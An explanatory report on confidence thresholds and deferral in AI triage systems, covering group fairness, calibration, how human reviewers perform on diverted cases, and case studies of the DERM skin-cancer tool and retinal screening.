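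Filtering can raise a group's accuracy and still leave it further behind other groups. Jones and colleagues showed that the lowest-accuracy group can do at least as well as under the random rule only if the share of its cases with confidence close to zero is sufficiently larger than everyone else's. If the model is wrong on 40% of that group's cases and 10% of everyone else's, the share must be at least four times as large, so a low threshold has to divert the group at least four times as often. A large gap in accuracy therefore tends either to widen or to turn into a large gap in coverage.

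Recent models follow the same pattern. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) used the same bird images to test three models that match photographs to text. When the possible answers were just "waterbird" and "landbird", all three models were wrong more than half the time on the worst group at about 90% coverage. Lowering coverage to about 70% reduced each model's overall error but increased its error on the worst group. For OpenAI's CLIP model, the overall error fell from 27.9% to 24.6%, while the worst group's rose from 57.2% to 60.8%. When the models chose among 200 species names instead, their error on the worst group was at most 31% and fell along with the overall error, as the 50% rule predicts.

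Replacing the confidence score didn't reliably help. Sahoo and colleagues found that one alternative evened out coverage across the bird groups but raised the overall error by about two points. On a second dataset of objects in different settings, it raised the error in the worst setting by 5 to 7 points.

Jones and colleagues had more success when they trained models to minimize the loss of whichever group was doing worst, a method called group distributionally robust optimization. This brought the groups' accuracies much closer together before any threshold was applied. Raising the threshold on these models then improved accuracy in every group, apart from some noisy results at very low coverage. The method requires a group label for each training example, which hospital records, like Columbia's, often lack.

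Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, found the same harm in models that predict a number, such as blood pressure. They proved that a stricter threshold helps every group if the model's features satisfy sufficiency, meaning that once the features are known, knowing a person's group would add nothing to the prediction.

### When low confidence means too little data

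*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) shows that accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if and only if there are no "inversion zones", which are bands of confidence where the answers are more accurate, on average, than those above the band. This condition doesn't depend on the shape of any curve. The small group in the scan example has an inversion zone, because the model is right in 80% of the cases below the threshold and 40% of those above it. The clinic as a whole shows no inversion at that threshold (73% below and 93% above), so someone has to check each group separately.

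Doku argues that a confidence threshold works when the model is uncertain because it has too little data, but can fail when circumstances have changed. One test used film ratings and treated a prediction as more certain if the model had more past ratings to go on. For users the model had never seen, withholding the least certain quarter of predictions reduced the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 points on the rating scale. When the model trained on early ratings and predicted later ones, the number of past ratings did not help detect changes in users' taste. Withholding the least certain tenth reduced the error slightly, from 1.027 to 1.021, but withholding a quarter raised it to 1.035, worse than with no threshold.

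In a medical test, the system assigned each of 10,000 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV to one of 12 care pathways. It was right 34.8% of the time without a confidence threshold, 86.4% when the threshold limited it to 8% of cases, and 98.6% when limited to 0.9%. The confidence score included the share of relevant items in each patient's record, so the threshold was partly a completeness check. The effect of thin records was probably small, since measures of how much data each patient had explained only about 2% of the variation in confidence. The accuracy figures are averages over all patients, so they could hide an inversion within a group.

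### Calibration by class and by group

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 80% are correct. Tang and Chen (2026) write in *OmniMed-Jev* that, in a filter, overconfidence lets wrong answers through with too little scrutiny, and underconfidence sends people to a reviewer when the model could have handled their cases.

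A model can be well calibrated overall but poorly calibrated for part of the population. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, studied models that predict which of 25 conditions an intensive care patient has. For a model that combined health records with chest X-rays, the average gap between predicted probability and actual frequency was 2.08 points. The gap was 49.20 points among patients who had the condition being predicted and 8.86 among those who didn't.

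Some of that difference would arise even in a perfectly calibrated model. Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition and nothing on file shows which ones. The model gives everyone a probability of 10%. Its overall error is zero, but it is 90 points too low for the patients who have the condition and 10 points too high for the rest. The figure of 49.20 therefore reflects both poor calibration and the difficulty of the diagnosis.

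Filtering by confidence can miss patients who have the condition. If the model gives one of them a 3% probability of having it, the model is confident that the condition is absent, and the filter accepts that wrong answer. The filter would send a patient with a probability of 45% to a clinician.

Withholding uncertain answers made the combined model worse. Its AUROC was 73.9% over all patients but averaged 70.5% across the range of confidence thresholds. Results tended to be worst for the conditions with the largest calibration errors among patients who had them. Giving rare conditions more weight in training raised the average to 76.4%, but the gains varied between conditions and were rarely statistically significant.

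Adjusting the probabilities afterwards often doesn't help, because most common adjustments keep the order of the cases. If an adjustment turns every 99% into 85% and every 90% into 75%, the same half of the cases still has the highest confidence. Rabanser and Papernot show that such adjustments can do little to improve the trade-off between coverage and accuracy. In the intensive care study, one such adjustment left the AUROC across thresholds at 70.5%.

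Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, measured how much this filtering can disadvantage a group. Language models answered the same multiple-choice questions in English and in 16 African languages. Their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 82% in English and 60% in the African languages. To keep its error rate no higher than in English, a model could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions. Recalibrating each language separately made the probabilities more accurate but left that share unchanged. The questions were also harder for the models in the African languages, so Grimbly could not tell how much of the difference came from the weaker confidence signal.

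### Right answers below the threshold

A confidence threshold can also disadvantage a group mainly by withholding answers. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sent 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages, to three commercial systems that classify what the user wants. They accepted an answer if the system gave it a probability of at least 90%. OpenAI's system correctly understood a request for the time in English, Swahili and Javanese, but the probability was 98% in English, 52% in Swahili and 30% in Javanese. Only the English speaker would have got an automatic reply.

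That system handled 59% of all English requests, 36% of Swahili requests and 27% of Javanese requests. The accepted answers had an error rate of at most 8.2% in any language on any of the three systems. But OpenAI's system sent 32% of all Swahili requests to a person even though it had the right answer, compared with 22% of English ones.

Setting a separate threshold for each language did not remove the gap. When Yao and colleagues set each language's threshold to allow 5% errors, coverage in English was still 17 to 19 points above the average of the other languages. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) explains that when every group has the same error limit, a group that is harder for the model will always get fewer answers.

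A confidence threshold can affect pupils evenly by gender but unevenly by age. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) studied models that predict how pupils will answer questions. A threshold that withheld about 20% of predictions withheld 19–22% for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender, but 15–18% for pupils in school years 5 to 8 and 22–29% for those in years 9 to 11. Whether the older pupils lose anything depends partly on how well a teacher judges the cases that the model leaves out.

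## What happens to the cases that are turned away

A confidence threshold harms the older pupils if a teacher judges them less accurately than the model would have, and helps them if the teacher is more accurate. Similarly, whether anyone diverted by a filter gains depends on how often the fallback pathway is wrong about them compared with the model.

### Counting the errors

If c is the coverage, then with the filter in place

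total error = c × (AI error on accepted cases) + (1 − c) × (fallback error on diverted cases).

If the AI handled everyone, the total would be

c × (AI error on accepted cases) + (1 − c) × (AI error on diverted cases).

The AI makes the same errors on accepted cases with or without the filter, so the filter lowers total error only if the fallback makes fewer mistakes on the diverted cases than the AI would have made on them. The AI's accuracy on accepted cases can't be used to tell whether it does.

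Suppose a filter checks 10,000 people, accepts 8,000 and diverts the rest. The AI makes errors on 2% of the accepted people and would make errors on 12% of the diverted ones. The filter diverts 1,350 (15%) of the 9,000 people in Group A and 650 (65%) of the 1,000 people in Group B. The table uses the same assumed error rates for both groups.

| Who handles the 2,000 diverted people | Total errors | Group A | Group B | AI's error on accepted people |
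|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI (no filter) | 400 | 3.5% | 8.5% | 2% |
| A fallback that is wrong 8% of the time | 320 | 2.9% | 5.9% | 2% |
| A fallback that is wrong 15% of the time | 460 | 3.95% | 10.45% | 2% |

A clinic that monitored only the AI's answers would see 2% every time and could not tell the best row from the worst.

The filter changes a group's error rate by

(share of the group diverted) × (fallback error − AI error on diverted cases).

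Group B's share is more than four times group A's, so the fallback affects group B more than four times as much, whether it helps or harms.

The table compares the filter with using the AI on everyone, but the filter can also be compared with the clinic before it had any AI. Suppose the clinicians used to review all 10,000 people and were wrong about 3% of those the filter would accept and 10% of those it would divert, for a total of 440 errors. Suppose also that once the AI takes the 8,000 easier cases, the clinicians' error rate on the remaining 2,000 rises to 11%. Total errors fall to 380, and group A's error rate falls from 4.05% to 3.35%, but group B's rises from 7.55% to 7.85%. Compared with the clinic before AI, the filter has moved risk onto group B, even though group B's error rate would have been higher still (8.5%) with the AI handling everyone. If the clinicians' error rate on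 the diverted cases had stayed at 10%, both groups' error rates would have fallen.

An AI can be far less accurate on the cases it passes to people than on those it keeps. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) used an AI system to sort photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti by whether they showed an animal. The AI correctly classified 97.8% of the photographs it kept and 57.7% of those it passed to people.

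The count of errors also treats all mistakes as equally bad. Zhan (2026), in *MPD2-Router*, a system that decides whether an AI or one of several experts should judge a photograph for glaucoma, gives a missed case a higher cost than a false alarm. The cost of a case is

AI's cost + d × (expert's cost + price of the expert's time − AI's cost),

where d is 1 if the system diverts the case and 0 if it doesn't. Diverting is worthwhile when the part in brackets is negative. Because the price of the expert's time is included, the system can leave a patient with the AI even when an expert would be slightly less likely to make a mistake.

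### How a system learns which cases to pass on

A confidence threshold doesn't account for how well people would do on a case, so it can send them one that they find even harder than the AI does. Learning to defer tries to avoid this by using records of how people did on past cases. One method trains a second model to estimate the probability that a person would judge a case correctly, and diverts the case if that probability is higher than the AI's confidence in its own answer. Another method trains the AI and the rule for diverting cases together.

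Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, tested the method with a second model on 196 people, who had to say which of 16 things, such as a bear or a boat, appeared in a distorted photograph. People given the images that the AI passed on got 84.5% right, while the AI would have got 60% of them right. People given a random selection of images got 67.1% right. The AI alone was right on 75.8% of the whole test set, and the combination of AI and people reached 80.0%. These figures imply that the AI passed on about one image in six and was right on about 79% of the rest.

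The maker of a medical AI product may not let anyone retrain it. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind that needs only three facts about each past case: the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion, and whether the patient had the disease. From these it estimates how often clinicians and the AI are right at each score, separately for people with and without the disease. It sends a new case to a clinician if it estimates that clinicians do better than the AI at that score. The hospital decides how to weigh missed disease against false alarms.

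On mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, CoDoC found about the same share of cancers as the usual procedure, in which two people read every image and a third may settle disagreements. It reduced false alarms by 25% and lowered the number of human readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7.

CoDoC diverted women over 70 more often than others. The AI alone gave these women more false alarms than a human reader did. CoDoC removed much of that excess, but it did not give them fewer false alarms than the reader.

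Deferral also may not help. Dvijotham and colleagues tried CoDoC with five commercial products that look for signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays, using data from 23,954 people in Dhaka. It reduced false alarms for three of them. The other two were already much better than the radiologists, and CoDoC gained almost nothing with them even when the researchers let it choose its deferral rule using the test answers, which no real system could do. Sending a case from such a product to a radiologist because the AI was unsure could put the patient in the bottom row of the table above.

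All these CoDoC results come from simulations that combined the AI's scores with past human readings. Clinicians made those readings while working through the whole range of cases, not a set selected by a machine. The simulations therefore assume that clinicians would read a diverted case as accurately as they did when it was mixed in with ordinary ones.

### Whether people do as well on the cases that are left

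Hemmer's experiment doesn't settle this, because the two groups saw different images. The AI had picked images that people were likely to get right, so people would probably have scored well on them in any setting. A third group saw the same selection without knowing that an AI had chosen it and got 83.7% right, so knowing about the AI's role made no measurable difference.

In the Serengeti study, telling people that the AI had deferred a case to them did help. Bondi and colleagues showed 198 people 80 deferred photographs, chosen so that the AI was right about half of them. Each photograph came with no message, a note that the AI had deferred, the AI's prediction, or both the note and the prediction. People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% with only the note. The researchers suggest that the note made people expect a difficult image and concentrate harder.

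Showing the prediction lowered average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. When the prediction was wrong and appeared without the note, people were right only 41.9% of the time, which is worse than chance. Wrong predictions lowered accuracy more than correct ones raised it, because people already tended to agree with the AI on the images it got right.

Many of the images that were difficult for the AI were also difficult for people. Without seeing a prediction, people were right about 66.3% of the images that the AI classified correctly and 50.5% of those it got wrong. An AI can therefore correctly identify a case it is likely to get wrong and still pass it to someone who can only guess. People were much better than the AI on Hemmer's images, so the benefit of passing cases to people depends heavily on which cases the system picks.

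Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested 259 clinicians, mostly hospital doctors, instead of volunteers recruited online. The clinicians chose treatments for written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, the chronic lung disease COPD, or any combination of these, and each condition needed its own treatment.

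Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. Half the clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. For the other half, the system withheld predictions likely to be wrong and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. It still showed these clinicians its predictions for the patient's other conditions. The table covers only the conditions for which a prediction was wrong or withheld.

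| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding a prediction protected patients from unneeded treatment, but they missed treatments they needed about as often as when clinicians saw the wrong prediction. The difference in overall accuracy (62% versus 55%) could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant.

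Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the deferral as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it didn't mean this. Or the conditions the AI did mention may have come to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool at work and by 2 points among those who had. The study was too small to test that difference properly, and the clinicians who had used such tools were also more likely to be physicians.

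The three cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain part of the change. But the researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, and withheld every wrong one. A real filter would miss some, so clinicians would face both wrong predictions and deferrals.

A clinic doing the accounting above has to measure the fallback's error rate among people working with the filter in place. Before the AI arrived, this clinic's clinicians missed 31% of needed treatments. If the clinic had used that rate, it would have underestimated the harm to the diverted patients.

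### Lopsided piles

A filter can also change the mix of cases a reviewer sees. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained an AI to recognise a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, a condition present in 3.21% of the training images. They applied three methods of choosing which cases to pass on: a confidence threshold, a comparison with predicted human accuracy, and joint training. When the AI handled 90% of cases, the methods passed on 38% to 48% of the X-rays that showed a collapsed lung.

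That percentage is the share of patients with a collapsed lung whose X-rays were diverted, not the share of diverted X-rays that show one. If collapsed lungs were as rare in the test images as in training, the methods also diverted about 9% of patients without one, and collapsed lungs made up only 12–16% of the diverted X-rays.

For three other datasets, the researchers made one class rare in training and measured its share of the cases turned away. For photographs of galaxies, the share rose from about half to about 90% under two of the methods, and to 67% under the method that compares the AI with people. For tweets sorted into hate speech, offensive language and neither, it rose from about half to roughly 90% under all three methods. A kind of case that was rare in training can therefore make up most of what a reviewer sees.

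To find out how this affects people, Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 volunteers to each classify 150 galaxies as smooth or non-smooth. They told the volunteers that an AI had passed the images on. They drew everyone's images from the same two collections and varied only the mix.

| Mix of images | Smooth galaxies right | Non-smooth galaxies right | All images right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each | 72% | 78% | 75% |
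| 90% smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% |
| 90% non-smooth | 79% | 65% | 66% |

Two of these figures, the 78% and the 65% for non-smooth galaxies, follow from the averages for all images. People did worse on whichever kind of galaxy was common and better on whichever was rare. The main analysis gave the two kinds equal weight, so losses on one largely cancelled gains on the other, and the overall effect of the mix was not statistically significant. In an actual pile, most cases belong to the common kind, and people's accuracy on those images was about ten percentage points lower.

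The cause may be that people expected a more even mix. Volunteers with lopsided sets were more likely to be wrong when they switched answers after a long run of identical ones. Students sometimes make the same mistake in multiple-choice exams when the correct answer is "C" five times in a row. The researchers call this analysis exploratory. Earlier research on airport security and breast screening found the reverse, with people missing rare targets more often.

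The volunteers had no special training, got no feedback and spent about ten minutes on the task, so a radiologist might behave quite differently. If the pattern held in a clinic, it would matter most where a rare condition makes up most of the pile, because reviewers would do worse on the cases the AI couldn't handle. In the X-ray example, the filter makes the pile more evenly split between patients with and without a collapsed lung than the unfiltered stream, where about 97% don't have one. The same effect might make reviewers more accurate overall there.

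### Staffing and queues

Filters save reviewers' time, but estimates of the saving can be too high. Bondi and colleagues estimate that people would spend about 3 hours a month on the diverted photographs, compared with 302 hours if they looked at all 109,000. The larger figure works out at 10 seconds per photograph, but the researchers also say that an easy one takes 1 second. At that speed for the easy ones, people could review the whole month's photographs in about 33 hours, including the 3 hours for the diverted ones. The AI would still save roughly nine-tenths of the work, but that is about 30 hours a month, a tenth of the saving the published figures suggest.

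The same mistake could leave a clinic short of staff. Suppose a clinician needs 5 minutes to review each of the 8,000 accepted people in the earlier example and 15 minutes for each of the 2,000 diverted people. Reviewing everyone would take 1,167 hours, and reviewing only the diverted people would take 500, so the filter removes 80% of the cases but only 57% of the work. A manager who cut the clinicians' hours by 80% would leave 233 hours, enough to review 933 of the 2,000 people. The others would wait, and most of any delay would fall on people whose cases the AI couldn't handle.

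In mammography, CoDoC reduced the number of readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. If the diverted mammograms take longer than average to read, the time saved is proportionally smaller.

Some systems return the case to the AI when nobody is free. In Zhan's design, each expert is marked as available or unavailable for each patient, and the AI's answer stands if none is available. The system also limits the share of cases it may divert, and a hospital with few experts can set a low limit. In the 10,000-person example, suppose the fallback is wrong 8% of the time but has nobody free for half of the diverted people. Those people get the AI's answer, which is wrong 12% of the time. Total errors rise from 320 to 360, and group B's error rate rises from 5.9% to 7.2%.

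In Zhan's data, an expert counted as available for an image if the data included that expert's decision on it. This tests whether the system respects staffing limits, but it doesn't measure queues in a real clinic. None of the studies in this section measured how long diverted people waited. They also can't show whether reviewers lose skill after months of seeing only the cases the AI leaves them, because the longest experiment with people took about half an hour. In the galaxy experiment, accuracy stayed level over the 150 images, but that covers only about the first ten minutes of work.

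### When freed time helps the people turned away

The 933 people in the understaffed clinic result from a staffing decision that a manager could change. If the clinicians kept all 1,167 hours, they would have 35 minutes for each diverted person instead of 15. They could phone people like Joan to book a new blood test, or ask a colleague for a second opinion. The fallback's error rate might then fall from 15% to below the AI's 12%, and group B would gain the most because the filter diverts so many of its members.

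Breast screening provides some evidence that human attention can go where it is more useful. *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (Applied Radiology, 2025) describes a study of more than 41,000 Dutch mammograms. It found that dividing the readings between AI and radiologists could have cut the radiologists' workload by 38%, while detecting about as many cancers and calling back about as many women for more tests. The study used old images, so radiologists could not spend the saved time on the women whose mammograms they still had to read.

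A study that followed women through screening as it happened found a larger benefit. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the AI cleared mammograms it classed as low risk, about two-thirds of the total, and radiologists read the rest. The cancer detection rate rose by 15%. Since no radiologist read the cleared mammograms, the additional cancers must have come from the third that radiologists read. If the women were otherwise similar to those in ordinary screening, the women diverted to radiologists were more likely to have their cancers found than they would have been without the AI. The extra time may have helped the radiologists, or the AI's assessment may have guided them.

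The share of women called back for more tests also rose by nearly 15%. About the same proportion of these women had cancer as before, so the extra callbacks were no more wasteful than the usual ones, but more healthy women went through the worry of a callback.

In this design, the women who lose a human reader are those whose mammograms the filter accepts. If the AI wrongly classes a mammogram as low risk, no radiologist will look at it, and the cancer may go unnoticed until the woman's next screening or until she develops symptoms.

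## Filters in skin-cancer and eye screening

The mammography system sorted women by how worrying their images looked. AI services for skin cancer and diabetic eye disease first check whether the AI can use an image at all. Some have published how many patients fail this check and why, and their figures also give some idea of how ill those patients are.

### DERM's rules

DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), from the British company Skin Analytics, suggests diagnoses for skin lesions (moles, sores and other marks) from magnified photographs. Hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) use it for patients whose family doctors have referred them urgently with suspected skin cancer. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) evaluated it at hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk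 between July 2021 and October 2022.

Suppose that Joan's doctor refers her because of a dark patch on the sole of her foot. At a photography clinic, a clinical photographer or healthcare assistant takes pictures of it with a smartphone and a dermoscope, a magnifying lens that lights the skin. The same person checks the patch against DERM's intended use, which rules out lesions that

- are more than 15 mm across, and so don't fit under the lens;
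- are open or ulcerated;
- lie under hair, a tattoo or a scar;
- are under a nail, on the palms, soles or genitals, or on a moist surface such as the inside of the mouth;
- have already had a biopsy;
- could not be cancer, such as a rash.

DERM also doesn't assess anyone under 18 or anyone with more than three suspicious lesions.

Joan's patch is ineligible for DERM because of where it is on her body, so her photographs go straight to a hospital dermatologist, who reviews them on a screen (teledermatology). If the patch had been on her arm, DERM would have analysed the photographs first. If it had found nothing suspicious, it would have marked her for discharge, and a dermatologist working with the company would have checked that decision. Anything suspicious would have gone to the hospital dermatologist for the same review that ineligible patches get.

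### Who failed the check

DERM assessed 10,925 of the 14,500 cases seen at the two hospitals (75%). In *Response*, a reply to critics, Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2024) explained why it did not assess the other 3,575. The last two columns give each reason's share of all cases at each hospital.

| Reason DERM did not assess the lesion | Number | Birmingham | West Suffolk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too large for the lens | 786 | 5.9% | 3.0% |
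| Open or ulcerated | 693 | 5.4% | 1.7% |
| Hair, tattoos or scars | 588 | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| Network or image quality problems | 498 | 3.8% | 1.8% |
| Nails, moist surfaces, palms or soles | 435 | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| More than one reason | 403 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| No dermoscopic image possible | 153 | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Earlier biopsy or genital site | 19 | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| All reasons | 3,575 | 26.4% | 16.3% |

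The rules were the same at both hospitals, but Birmingham diverted a much larger share of its patients. Its staff recorded an open or ulcerated lesion about three times as often. Patients in Birmingham may have waited longer before they saw a doctor, or staff there may have been quicker to call a scab an ulcer, but the table doesn't show which.

About 650 of the 3,575 cases failed because of the network, the image quality or difficulty taking a dermoscopic picture. Large lesions fail because of the lens, so a wider lens might let DERM assess them. But some reasons for failing are also signs of disease. Cancers tend to grow, a sore that doesn't heal is a well-known warning sign of skin cancer, and doctors class a melanoma as more advanced if it has ulcerated. Large lesions and open ones make up 41% of the diverted cases, and some of the cases with more than one reason were probably both large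 and open.

### Cancers among the diverted lesions

*Accuracy of an artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Marsden, Kemos and colleagues, 2024) reports some of the cancers that the rules left out of an earlier trial at a London hospital. The trial recruited patients with 867 lesions and analysed 789 of them, including 8 melanomas and 13 squamous cell carcinomas, another cancer that can spread. The 78 lesions left out included at least 3 more melanomas and 4 more squamous cell carcinomas. Four of these seven were too large for the lens, one lay on a scar, and two had no image.

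The analysis left out 9% of all the lesions but a quarter of the cases of these two cancers (7 of 28). These cancers made up 9% of the lesions left out and 2.7% of those analysed. Because only seven cases were left out, the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

The published totals also allow a rough estimate of how common cancer was among the diverted cases in Birmingham and West Suffolk. Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024), in a critical commentary that shares the evaluation's title, counted 1,833 skin cancers in the 14,500 cases. Thomas and colleagues based DERM's accuracy figures on lesions that it had assessed, that had a final diagnosis, and that came from patients who had agreed to research. Those lesions included 1,150 cancers, which leaves 683. Since 96.7% of patients agreed to research, refusals would explain only about 40 of these. If all the rest were in the diverted cases,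 about 18% of the diverted cases had cancer, compared with about 11% of the accepted ones.

That estimate is shaky because one total counts cases and the other counts lesions, and some cancers that DERM assessed may have dropped out of the accuracy analysis for other reasons. But the estimate agrees with the London trial, and both suggest that the patients diverted from DERM are more like the untested patients at clinic B, who included some of the sickest people, than those at clinic A.

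The rules may also divert people with darker skin who have lesions on their palms, soles or nails, which Thomas and colleagues point out are where these patients are most likely to develop melanoma. Nobody can calculate how often DERM's filter stops these patients, because staff recorded no skin type for 44% of the lesions in the accuracy analysis and the evaluation didn't collect ethnicity. Only 94 of the 8,571 lesions in that analysis came from people recorded as having the two darkest of six skin types, and only one of the 94 was a confirmed cancer (of a slow-growing kind), so DERM's ability to detect cancer in these patients is also largely unknown.

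### The dispute over selection bias

The evaluation reported that DERM caught 95–100% of melanomas and concluded that hospitals could safely stop having a dermatologist check the lesions DERM marked for discharge. Anderson and colleagues objected that the evaluation left 24.7% of cases unassessed without a breakdown of the reasons. They argued that an estimate of how many cancers a test catches should come from consecutive patients, with a full account of anyone left out. Otherwise, staff might have kept back the ambiguous lesions, which would make DERM look better than it is.

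Thomas and colleagues replied with the breakdown. They denied any selection bias, arguing that every licensed medical device has exclusion criteria to prevent inappropriate use. The excluded patients went directly to a dermatologist. Three of the six people who signed the reply work for Skin Analytics.

Whether the exclusions cause bias depends on the claim. They don't distort the claim that DERM catches at least 95% of melanomas among lesions it is licensed to assess. But a hospital manager might want to know what share of all the melanomas in referred patients DERM would catch. The published figure doesn't show this, because the diverted cases seem to include a disproportionate share of the cancers. The breakdown of reasons for exclusion also weakens one of the critics' suspicions, since none of the reasons is that a lesion was hard to diagnose. Some suspicion remains because someone had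 to judge whether each lesion was "open" or "obscured", and the hospitals' rates for open lesions differed threefold.

The critics' other objection was about patients still waiting for a diagnosis. The share of cases with a recorded cancer fell from 15.9% to 8.0% in Birmingham and from 15.5% to 9.6% in West Suffolk between the first and second versions of the software. A software update can't change how many patients have cancer, so Anderson and colleagues inferred that many cancers in the later period had yet to appear in the data. Thomas and colleagues blamed delays in biopsies and laboratory results and accepted that more missed cancers might emerge, but said they had counted waiting patients as not discharged, never as benign.

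A panel can also apply an eligibility rule after the AI has assessed a lesion. The first version of DERM labelled three rare skin cancers as benign. Three dermatologists and an AI expert reviewed the mistakes and decided that two of the lesions, deposits of melanoma beneath normal-looking skin, should never have gone to DERM. The evaluation still counted both as errors. If an evaluator removed ineligible lesions only when the AI got them wrong, the AI's reported accuracy would rise without any change in its answers.

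### Manchester and the official guidance

*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,230 lesions that DERM handled in its first three months at a hospital in the Manchester area, from November 2024. The size limit there was 2.3 cm, compared with 1.5 cm in the earlier evaluation. These lesions had already passed the eligibility rules, but 208 images (17%) were still unsuitable for the AI, and a dermatologist reviewed them remotely instead.

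DERM produced a suggestion for another 311 lesions that a remote dermatologist also checked. The dermatologist discharged 231 and referred 80 for an in-person appointment. Doctors biopsied 35 of the 80 and found four cancers that DERM had called benign. The remaining 711 lesions went directly to a dermatologist in person.

The paper counts 274 lesions discharged before an in-person appointment as appointments saved by the AI. Only 231 of them were among the 311 lesions on which DERM had given an opinion. The other 43 probably came mostly from the 208 lesions with unusable images. If so, a person made those decisions without the AI's help, and a manager who credited them to the software would overestimate how much time it saves dermatologists.

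Earnshaw and colleagues report that DERM caught 95.3% of cancers among lesions that went to biopsy, but that figure leaves out lesions with no AI diagnosis. The paper also can't show whether unusable images were more common in some ethnic groups. Of the 1,230 lesions, 16 belonged to patients recorded as Asian, 4 to patients recorded as African, and 195 to patients of unknown ethnicity. Skin cancer is rare in Black and Asian people in Britain, who account for less than 0.5% of diagnosed cases according to Marsden and colleagues, so a single hospital would need many years to collect enough patients.

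*Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), guidance from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), allows NHS teledermatology services to use the AI product DERM for adults on the urgent pathway while researchers gather more evidence. According to NICE's *The technologies*, DERM can work automatically or with a health professional checking its decisions. According to NICE's *Committee discussion*, patients should learn enough about waiting times and accuracy to decide whether to accept the AI. Patients who decline would also need a fallback pathway.

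If hospitals let DERM discharge patients with no human check, some accepted patients will lose a safeguard that diverted patients keep. In Manchester, the four people whose cancers DERM called benign would have been discharged. A dermatologist would still have assessed the 208 people with unusable images, though from photographs that had already failed a quality check.

### Photographs of the retina

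Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness if untreated. Screening programmes photograph the retina to look for early damage. Most AI systems for this task include a check that rejects ungradable photographs, which are too dark, blurred or incomplete to judge.

Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, studied a system from Google and its sister company Verily that had screened more than 600,000 people in the state of Tamil Nadu. They drew a random sample of 4,537 photographs, one per patient, and three American ophthalmologists agreed on a reading of each. The AI rejected 947 (20.9%) as ungradable for retinopathy and the ophthalmologists rejected 596 (13.1%), so the AI rejected at least 351 photographs that the ophthalmologists could read.

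The developers had set the filter strictly so that the system would grade only good images. Among the photographs it could grade, the system caught 97.0% of severe cases, and it still referred the patients whose severe disease it underrated. But the strict setting also led to referrals, because the service sent a patient to an eye doctor if either eye was ungradable. In the sample, the AI rejected 947 photographs and found moderate or worse retinopathy in 674, so more photographs were grounds for referral because they were ungradable than because they showed retinopathy.

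Reported rates of ungradable images vary widely. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Tran, Estevez and colleagues, 2025) reviews 18 studies and gives a range of 3–24%. That range comes from only three of the studies, and others reported higher rates. In a German general practice, the AI rejected 36% of images and an ophthalmologist rejected 16%. In a Taiwanese hospital, 31% of photographs were not good enough for analysis even though a trained technician had taken them all in a dark room.

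Some eye images are unusable because of the room or the procedure. Clinics often use eye drops to widen the pupil, which lets more light into the camera. At the primary care sites in one American study, 90% of patients had a usable image at the first attempt, and 97% did when staff gave drops to those who needed them. The Indian service also used drops, but only after up to three failed photographs of each eye. *Implementing and evaluating a fully functional AI-enabled model for chronic eye disease* (Skevas, Pérez de Olaguer and colleagues, 2024) describes a system tested in Hamburg that scored each image within seconds and prompted the nurse to retake poor ones, so the fallback pathway was a second photograph while the patient was still in the chair.

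### Whose eyes fail

In the Indian sample, the AI rejected the photographs of 32.5% of people over 60 and 14.9% of younger people. People over 60 made up a third of the sample and just over half of the rejections. The gap between men (22.2%) and women (19.5%) was much smaller. Brant and colleagues suspect the cause is cloudy lenses and pupils that don't open fully, both more common with age, but they couldn't confirm this because nobody had photographed the front of the eye. In an American study included in Tran and colleagues' review, 94% of images were gradable in patients under 70 and 85% in older patients. Researchers in six of the review's 18 studies named cataract or other cloudiness in the eye as an obstacle.

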